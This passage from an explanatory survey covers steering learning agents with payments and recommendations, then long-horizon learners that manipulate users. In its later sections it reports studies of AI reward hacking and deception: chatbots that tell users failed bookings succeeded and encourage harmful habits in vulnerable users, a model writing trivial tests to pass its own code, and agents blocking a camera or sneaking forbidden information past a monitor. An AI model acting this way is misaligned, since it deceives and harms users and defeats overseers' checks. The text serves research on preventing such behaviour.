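With 20 hunters, the second payment has to be more than ten times the largest payoff in the game. Zhang and colleagues show that steering becomes possible again if the maximum payment can grow with T, but the bound then shrinks only as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times before. These are worst-case results. In most of the games they simulated, a maximum payment of 8 or less brought a standard learning algorithm exactly to the target.

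Payments also fail for some equilibria in which players have to act at random. Suppose two players each gain 1 if their choices match and lose 1 if they differ, while a bystander loses 10 whenever they match. The equilibrium with the highest total payoff has both players choosing at random, but they can always settle on matching choices instead, and only payments that never fade would prevent this. Zhang and colleagues solve this by letting the planner give each player private advice. The planner can then use the same kind of payment rule to steer players towards following the advice.

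The planner still has to find a good target, which takes a manageable amount of computation if the game is small enough to write out in full. This is consistent with Barman and Ligett's hardness result, which concerns games with a short description but an enormous number of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues also give a version that learns the best equilibrium while steering towards it, at a slower rate of T^(−1/6).

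### When the target is not an equilibrium

Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, reach a less encouraging result. Two players repeatedly decide whether to invest, without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. A planner wants both to invest every time. It knows the conditions, sends a public signal about them and can make payments. The researchers prove that in some games signals cannot achieve this, even when combined with payments that fade, so the planner must pay a constant amount on average.

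The two papers disagree because Zhang and colleagues require the target to be an equilibrium, while Yorulmaz and colleagues allow any combination of actions that the planner wants. In an invented example with two players, a lone investor earns 1 and a player who does not invest earns 0. If both invest, each earns 2 in good conditions and −3 in bad ones. When both conditions are equally likely, joint investment earns each player −0.5 on average, so each would do better by leaving investment to the other. To keep them both investing, the planner has to pay each at least 0.5 per round indefinitely.

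Signals cannot remove this cost. They can make joint investment look better on some days and worse on others, but its average stays at −0.5. Yorulmaz and colleagues therefore use signals more modestly, adding a single round of information design before the repeated game, which gives the players a better starting point and speeds up convergence by a constant factor.

Baumann and colleagues found the same difference in simulations. After the planner stopped paying, cooperation continued in the stag hunt but collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma. A planner with a limited budget should therefore first check whether the outcome it wants would be an equilibrium without the payments.

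### Finding out how the agents learn

No-regret learning is a weak assumption in some ways, but it generally requires players to take account of their whole history, whereas people often give too much weight to recent experience. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and current rewards, including the planner's payments. The replicator equation is an update rule of this kind.

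The planner does not know which rule the agents follow, but has a list F of candidates that includes the true one. It can simulate every candidate as often as it likes, but gets only one attempt with the real agents. This avoids a weakness of Yin and colleagues' experiments, where the population restarted after each episode. The planner looks for a strategy that maximises

average over f in F of E[β·G(final policy) − Σ payments],

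where f is a learning rule, G measures how good the agents' final policy is, and β sets how much that matters relative to cost. The strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can include its own learning. The planner trains it by reinforcement learning in the simulators, then deploys it without further training.

A full history is too large for the planner to handle directly. When there are only a few candidate types of learner, the planner can replace the history with the agents' current policy and a probability for each type. In one experiment, two agents played a stag hunt for 500 steps. Their learning speed varied randomly around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the planner started with even odds and saw ten speeds that averaged 1.0, Bayes' rule would give odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of the faster type.

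Success in the next table means that the agents finished within a small distance of the best outcome.

| Strategy | Slow learners: success / cost | Fast learners: success / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% / 10.6 | 100% / 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% / 7.6 | 100% / 5.6 |
| Works out which type it faces | 87% / 10.5 | 99% / 6.1 |

A planner that mistakes slow learners for fast ones pays too little and nearly always fails, while one that mistakes fast learners for slow ones succeeds but pays 46 per cent more than necessary. With fast learners, the adaptive strategy costs only 9 per cent more than the ideal, but it fails with 13 per cent of slow learners. If both types were equally likely, always preparing for slow learners would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time at an average cost of 9.4, compared with 93 per cent and 8.3 for the adaptive strategy. Always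 preparing for slow learners might therefore be the better choice where avoiding failure matters more than saving money.

When there are many candidates, Huang and colleagues have the planner first choose payments that reveal the most about the agents, and then steer as if its best guess were correct. They tested this on ten agents, each of which could be one of three types, giving 59,049 combinations. Some agents were greedy and learned more slowly when payments were high, which prolonged the payments. Greedy agents behave like ordinary ones until the payment passes a threshold, so small payments reveal nothing. With well-chosen payments, the planner identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while with random ones it took more than 300. The final results were close to those of a planner that knew the types from the start.

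The method can also work when the planner sees only the agents' behaviour. In a small grid world, Huang and colleagues used recordings of two neural-network agents' recent moves to steer them towards hunting a stag together. Without steering, the agents ended up hunting hares.

In all these experiments, the planner knew the game, and its list of candidates included the true one. Its objective also excludes anything after the final step, so a strategy can score well by bringing agents to a policy they would abandon as soon as the payments ended.

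### Recommendations without payments

Navigation services do not usually pay drivers, but they choose what drivers see. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, ask whether this is enough to steer simulated drivers on the road network from the Braess paradox. Drivers can take an upper route, a lower route, or a shortcut that uses the busy part of both. Each trip takes 2 units of time if everyone takes the shortcut, but only 1.5 if half the drivers take the upper route and half take the lower. This split is not an equilibrium, because a single driver who switched to the shortcut would need only 1 unit.

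The simulated drivers use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimated value for each action in each state. Here the state is the signal that the recommender shows, so each driver has a separate set of estimates for every signal. For example, a driver who sees blue might expect a travel time of 1.5 on the upper route and 1.6 on the shortcut, but only 1.4 on the shortcut after seeing red. The recommender can send this driver to the upper route by showing blue. It can also show red while the shortcut is jammed, so that a slow trip raises the driver's red estimate for the shortcut. The blue estimate stays at 1.6 even after the shortcut has become fast.

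Carissimo and colleagues tested this on 100 to 900 drivers over 10,000 steps. With three signals, the final result was about as good as with no recommendations, while with 93, travel times came very close to the best possible. More signals help because they make it more likely that at least one will lead a given driver to take the desired route. Random signals did worse than none, and a signal that never changes has no effect on learning.

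This seems to contradict the result that holding players away from an equilibrium requires permanent payments, but these drivers have large regrets that they never discover. Their exploration fades to zero during the simulation, so they stop testing the shortcut and keep believing it is slow. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that recommendations could not steer no-regret learners this way.

The recommender also has access to every driver's estimates, which no real service does, and it sacrifices trust for shorter trips. A recommendation is called aligned if the driver has learned to take the route it names. In one comparison, the recommender that achieved the shortest travel times often recommended routes that the drivers' estimates indicated they would not take, while a version that favoured aligned recommendations produced longer trips.

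A planner can also shape what players believe about one another. In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025), a coordinator gives each player a rule for how the others would react to its choices. Each player then optimises independently as if the rule were true. The coordinator picks rules that lead all players to the target outcome and correctly predict the others' actions there. A player at the target would see no error, but if it tried other actions, it might find that the rule was false.

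### Designing incentives at scale

Planning for one game at a time becomes expensive when an institution faces thousands of slightly different ones. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train a single neural network to propose incentives for a whole family of games. The training has four steps:

1. The network receives a description of a game and proposes payments or taxes.
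2. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts the equilibrium of the altered game.
3. The program scores that equilibrium by the designer's objective.
4. It calculates how a small change in the incentives would change the score, and adjusts the first network accordingly.

The fourth step requires an equilibrium that changes smoothly with the payoffs. Thoma and colleagues therefore use approximate correlated equilibria, including the coarse correlated equilibria that no-regret learners approach. A game may have many of these, so they select the one that spreads play most evenly.

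They used the same equilibrium predictors for three tasks, each with two players and up to 16 actions per player. In one, an employer could not see who had worked, so it offered payments that depended on the project's result. In another, taxes encouraged players to spread jobs across machines so that all the work finished sooner. The table gives results for correlated equilibria, first those predicted by the second network and then those calculated by an exact solver.

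| Measure | Predicted equilibrium | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's average gain | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Contracts that did not make the employer worse off | 79% | 52% |
| Average change in finishing time | −0.34 | −0.10 |
| Taxes that did not delay the finish | 88% | 57% |

Most of the apparent benefit disappears under the exact solver. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the first network may be exploiting the predictor's errors, and propose training the predictor further on the games the first network produces. The results held up better in the third task, designing a game with a given equilibrium, where the average error under the exact solver was 0.175, compared with 0.400 for assuming random play.

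The method is fast once trained, but the computation it needs grows with the number of joint actions. Two players with 16 actions each have 256 joint actions, and ten such players have over a trillion. The method also assumes that players will reach the selected equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, as the stag hunt does, a planner would still have to steer the learners to that one.

### How steering can fail

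A wrong model of the learners can ruin a plan, as the 13 per cent success rate shows. Huang and colleagues' adaptive planner can correct its estimate of how the agents learn, but only among the candidate models on its list. If the agents learn in some other way, more data may only raise the probability it assigns to a wrong candidate.

Agents may also anticipate the planner. Suppose one company runs many of the stag hunters and knows that the bonus ends at 75 per cent cooperation. By holding cooperation at 74 per cent, it could collect an average of 5.19 per agent per round with a bonus of 3, compared with 4 from full cooperation without a bonus. The bonus of 3, which was the cheapest offer with naive learners, is therefore the easiest to exploit. A bonus of 1.1 would yield only 3.78, so the company would gain nothing by holding back. The guarantee is also safe here, because two colluding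 players who took turns to defect would receive 3 and 4, a total of 7, compared with the 8 they get by cooperating.

All these methods assume a single planner. If a rival pays people to defect, only the difference between the two offers matters. At 50 per cent cooperation, the planner would have to outbid its rival by more than 1. The rival has an easier task if it waits, because even at 90 per cent cooperation, a temporary bonus of slightly more than 0.6 for defecting would start a decline. The rival could stop paying once cooperation fell below 75 per cent.

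The mathematics of steering also applies whether or not the target is good. In Zhang and colleagues' proof that some targets require advice, the planner wants the players to do as badly as possible. In Huang and colleagues' ten-agent experiment, only the planner benefits from the outcome. Even planners with good intentions may disagree about the target. A regulator for banks and one for borrowers, for example, would disagree about the lending equilibria that Couto and colleagues describe. A target costs least to maintain when it is an equilibrium for the players being steered, but their payoffs may not include the effects on anyone else. If sellers can sustain high prices as an equilibrium, a planner working for them needs only payments that fade over time to lead them there, and their customers pay the higher prices.

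## When a long horizon rewards influencing people

A planner that steers other learners changes their behaviour on purpose. A reinforcement learner with a long horizon can also change people's behaviour, even if nobody intended it to. If its reward depends on how people react, it may earn more by first making them easier to please or predict. The loan forecast that lowered its loss by lowering repayment in the weaker group was a simple case. The foresight that lets a bank invest in its borrowers could also lead a video service to encourage bad habits in its viewers for later reward. A short horizon may therefore protect the viewers, even though it keeps the bank in its trap.

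### Easier users instead of better predictions

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. They call this auto-induced distributional shift. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning its readers' tastes better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when a good collision warning leads drivers to avoid the crashes it predicts.

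A myopic recommender gains nothing this round from changing its readers, so it should behave as if the incentive to change them did not exist. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and built two small "unit tests" to check whether it stays hidden. In one, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
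| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1, so it increases the discounted return at any discount factor above one-half. The bank's sacrifice has the same structure, but here cooperating represents giving up reward now to change users, which the designer does not want. The learner's discount factor is zero, and it passes the test if it defects.

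In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. However, a forecast above 0.5 for one number removes all the variation in the other in the next round. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, a forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it by 1 in the next round.

Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had the same immediate loss or reward, but large populations often failed both tests. The replacement step compared learners after the benefits of their earlier actions had appeared, so it copied the learners that had taken those actions.

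Some populations failed even when the outer layer made a comparison after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation is correlated with high rewards. Because of the same correlation, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer layer mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a specially chosen starting point. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

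The proposed remedy is context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that invests in one copy moves on before the benefit arrives, so the next learner receives it. In most cases this brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary learners, but cooperation still reached 20 per cent when there were ten learners and a comparison after every step.

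Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, with and without population-based training. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. A single user type typically dominated after a few hundred steps. At the same accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did once accuracy passed 60 per cent, and less below that level. Swapping probably failed because users changed in different ways in each copy of the service, so the best predictions in one copy were wrong in another.

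The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it cannot show how much real ones do. But it shows that the way developers select models can matter as much as the loss they train on. If a company trains a recommender only on immediate clicks, then keeps whichever version has the best figures after three months, its selection adds an outer layer of optimisation with a three-month horizon. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) describe companies' strategic use of machine learning as "human-driven RL". Long product tests can reveal that users have learned to ignore ads, but they can also favour a version that has made users more dependent on the product.

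### When the judge changes

If a system changes what people want, their later satisfaction is no longer a neutral measure of its performance. To model this, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a cognitive state θ to the Markov decision process. θ includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on it. Each action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, so it can change the standard by which the person judges later actions.

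They say a policy influences the person if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of the paths that θ could take. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. Side effects count, whether or not the system benefits from them. The definition is hard to apply to a news feed, which has to show something and so has no obvious way of doing nothing.

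In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist in the next round, and leaving him alone returns him to his original views. He rates the two actions as follows:

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

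Suppose the objective adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each action, which is roughly what a recommender does when it maximises engagement over many rounds. Leaving him alone for H rounds gives a total of 10H, and showing him conspiracy theories every time gives −100 + 100(H − 1). The totals are 20 and 0 over two rounds, and 30 and 100 over three, so converting Bob gives the higher total when the horizon is three rounds or longer.

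Converting Bob is also worthwhile under the earlier break-even condition if γ is high enough. With r_L = 10, r_I = −100, r_H = 100 and T = 1, γ must exceed 110/200, or 0.55. The formula that justified the bank's early losses also justifies turning Bob into someone he would have hated to become, because it applies equally whether later rewards rise because people are better off or because their judgements have changed.

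Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and a predictable, irreversible change. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than from the unchanged one, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to make the change.

A shorter horizon removes this incentive in Bob's case and prevents a learner from discovering influence that takes many steps. But it doesn't guard against influence that is rewarded immediately, and it can hide later harm. In another example, clickbait gets a higher rating than proper news at first but leaves the reader disillusioned, which lowers later ratings. A system with a one-round horizon chooses clickbait. One with a longer horizon shows proper news until the final round, then switches to clickbait because there are no later ratings to protect.

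### Whose judgement should count

A designer could instead keep the long horizon and change whose judgement the system tries to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, using Bob and several other invented people. Diana is tired and does not want her digital trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once energised, she is glad of the nudges and would want them even when tired. Her ratings match Bob's, but are about exercise instead of conspiracy theories. Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one.

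The table shows what each objective recommends over at least three rounds, if Bob starts with his original views and Diana starts tired.

| Whose judgement counts | Bob and Diana | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Influence both | Leave alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Influence both | Push into poetry | Ignores all earlier objections |
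| The person at the start | Leave both alone | Push into poetry | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Leave both alone | Push into poetry | Gives up on helping people improve further |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Leave both alone | Leave alone | Rules out teaching and therapy |
| The person now, one round at a time | Leave both alone | Push into poetry | Permits influence that pays at once |
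| One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Makes the designer decide who is right |
| Every version, with none worse off than under inaction | Leave both alone | Leave alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might approve of it nudging Diana. No general rule based only on the ratings can treat the two cases differently, because the ratings are identical. The designer can do so only by favouring the original Bob and the energised Diana, which means deciding in advance which changes are good.

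Counting only a person's initial judgement can trap them in their initial views, even though it seems to protect them. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would act to keep him one, even if he later had doubts. Periodic retraining might not help, because if the system had kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more of the same.

The last objective in the table is the most cautious one that still allows some influence. Lending to a weak pool might satisfy this objective for borrowers who go on to repay, since they would probably approve of the change both before and after it, but would not for borrowers who default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

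### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Bob's ratings are invented, but language models can learn to exploit feedback like his, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small open-weight model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

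Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, because users rated it poorly when it admitted the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. Both behaviours went well beyond the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

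The chatbot also learned which users to manipulate. In one version of the therapy task, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. This behaviour would barely change an average over all users, and the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not get worse.

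Two obvious safeguards were unreliable. Adding safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

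These experiments support only part of the case against long horizons. The conversations had just one or two steps, so manipulation did not need much foresight. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harm did not clearly increase. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective, but their results do not show this. The users were also simulated, and a real population may contain fewer people who reward harmful answers, or people who reward them for reasons that are harder to detect.

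### Short optimisation with a far-sighted overseer

A designer may want a system that acts with the future in mind but has no incentive to manipulate its own later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that tries to separate the two. The learner chooses each action to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not count towards earlier actions. The learner can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer sees in advance why each step is useful.

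The invented bank shows how this could still allow a worthwhile short-term loss. When only 20 per cent of the pool would repay, lending loses 0.6 per applicant. An overseer who expects loans to improve the pool could add a bonus of more than 0.6 for lending, which would lead a learner that looked only one round ahead to lend. If the overseer did not expect the improvement, they would add no bonus, and the bank would remain in the trap of not lending.

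Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model that first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, which poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. Under the same reward rules, training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code. The trivial tests resemble Bob's conversion because in both cases an early action weakens the standard for later ones.

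In a simpler experiment, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and get more reward. The fully myopic agent did not do this, but agents with longer horizons did. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. The researchers could often still find a horizon that was long enough for good performance but too short for cheating.

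MONA depends on the overseer predicting results instead of observing them. In a loan-review task, ordinary training taught a model to get forbidden information past a monitor, and MONA prevented this. The cheating returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made next, because approval that depends on outcomes brings back the incentive to manipulate them.

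*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the overseer in the grid experiment with a learned model, which is closer to what a real system would have. The table compares the original team's published results for a neural-network agent with Heath's best run.

| Training | Blocked the camera to earn more | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
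| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the poor performance to too little optimisation. It is still unknown whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

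MONA does not prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step. An agent still benefits from making its current action look good to the overseer, so MONA would not stop a chatbot from flattering users for an immediate thumbs-up. An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that nobody can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. The planner that drew free-riders back into Koster and colleagues' game found its policy by trial and error, and an overseer might not have approved its generous offers in advance.

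### Outcomes, limits, disclosure and consent

Rewarding outcomes that people endorse later keeps more of the benefit of foresight. Liang and colleagues' shopping adviser improved when ratings came after simulated customers had learned what they had bought. Farquhar and colleagues object that such feedback rewards manipulation carried out over several steps. Later ratings work well when they depend on a fact, such as a television's resolution, and the customer wanted the same thing beforehand. The objection holds for Bob, who would approve of his conversion afterwards. Later approval is therefore better evidence when the person would also have approved at the start.

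A learner whose actions are limited to a safe range can plan over any horizon. Gilbert and colleagues describe how Google used reinforcement learning to cool its data centres under safety constraints set by human operators. Such limits are harder to write for conversations, where the same sentence can inform one person and manipulate another, and the booking chatbot learned to get around its filter. Limits can also rule out short-term losses that would be useful later. A ban on loans that will probably end in default would protect the invented bank's borrowers from bad debts, but it would also keep the pool at 20 per cent.

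Gilbert and colleagues treat the horizon as a design choice that operators should disclose. In their example, a self-driving car with too short a horizon may brake hard just before every stop sign. With too long a horizon, it may drive far below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles ahead, which frustrates everyone behind it. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary by one of the co-authors, adds that agents can shift burdens onto others depending on the horizon.

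They propose public "Reward Reports" that state what a system optimises, how far ahead it looks and which alternatives its designers rejected. Operators would update the reports as the system and its surroundings changed, and regulators or affected communities could use them to challenge a design. Disclosure lets the system keep planning ahead, but the incentive to influence people remains, so a report helps only if somebody can force a change. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that a useful report would also have to cover model selection, because a system with a stated discount factor of zero could still end up influencing people if the company picks the version with the best retention after a year.

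Asking for consent can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's even when their ratings don't. If the system explained its plan beforehand, Diana might agree to nudges on a day when she felt energetic, while Bob would refuse. The system could then plan far ahead for Diana without being allowed to change Bob. But people do not always agree with their past selves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction. The designer still has to decide which request the assistant should follow.

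A system that is rewarded more when people consent has an incentive to influence their answer, so someone with no stake in the result should ask for consent. Individual consent is less practical when a system affects a whole population. A lender's cut-off for approving loans can influence people long before they apply, and the lender may never learn who they are. Approval for such influence would have to come from public rules that those people can help shape.
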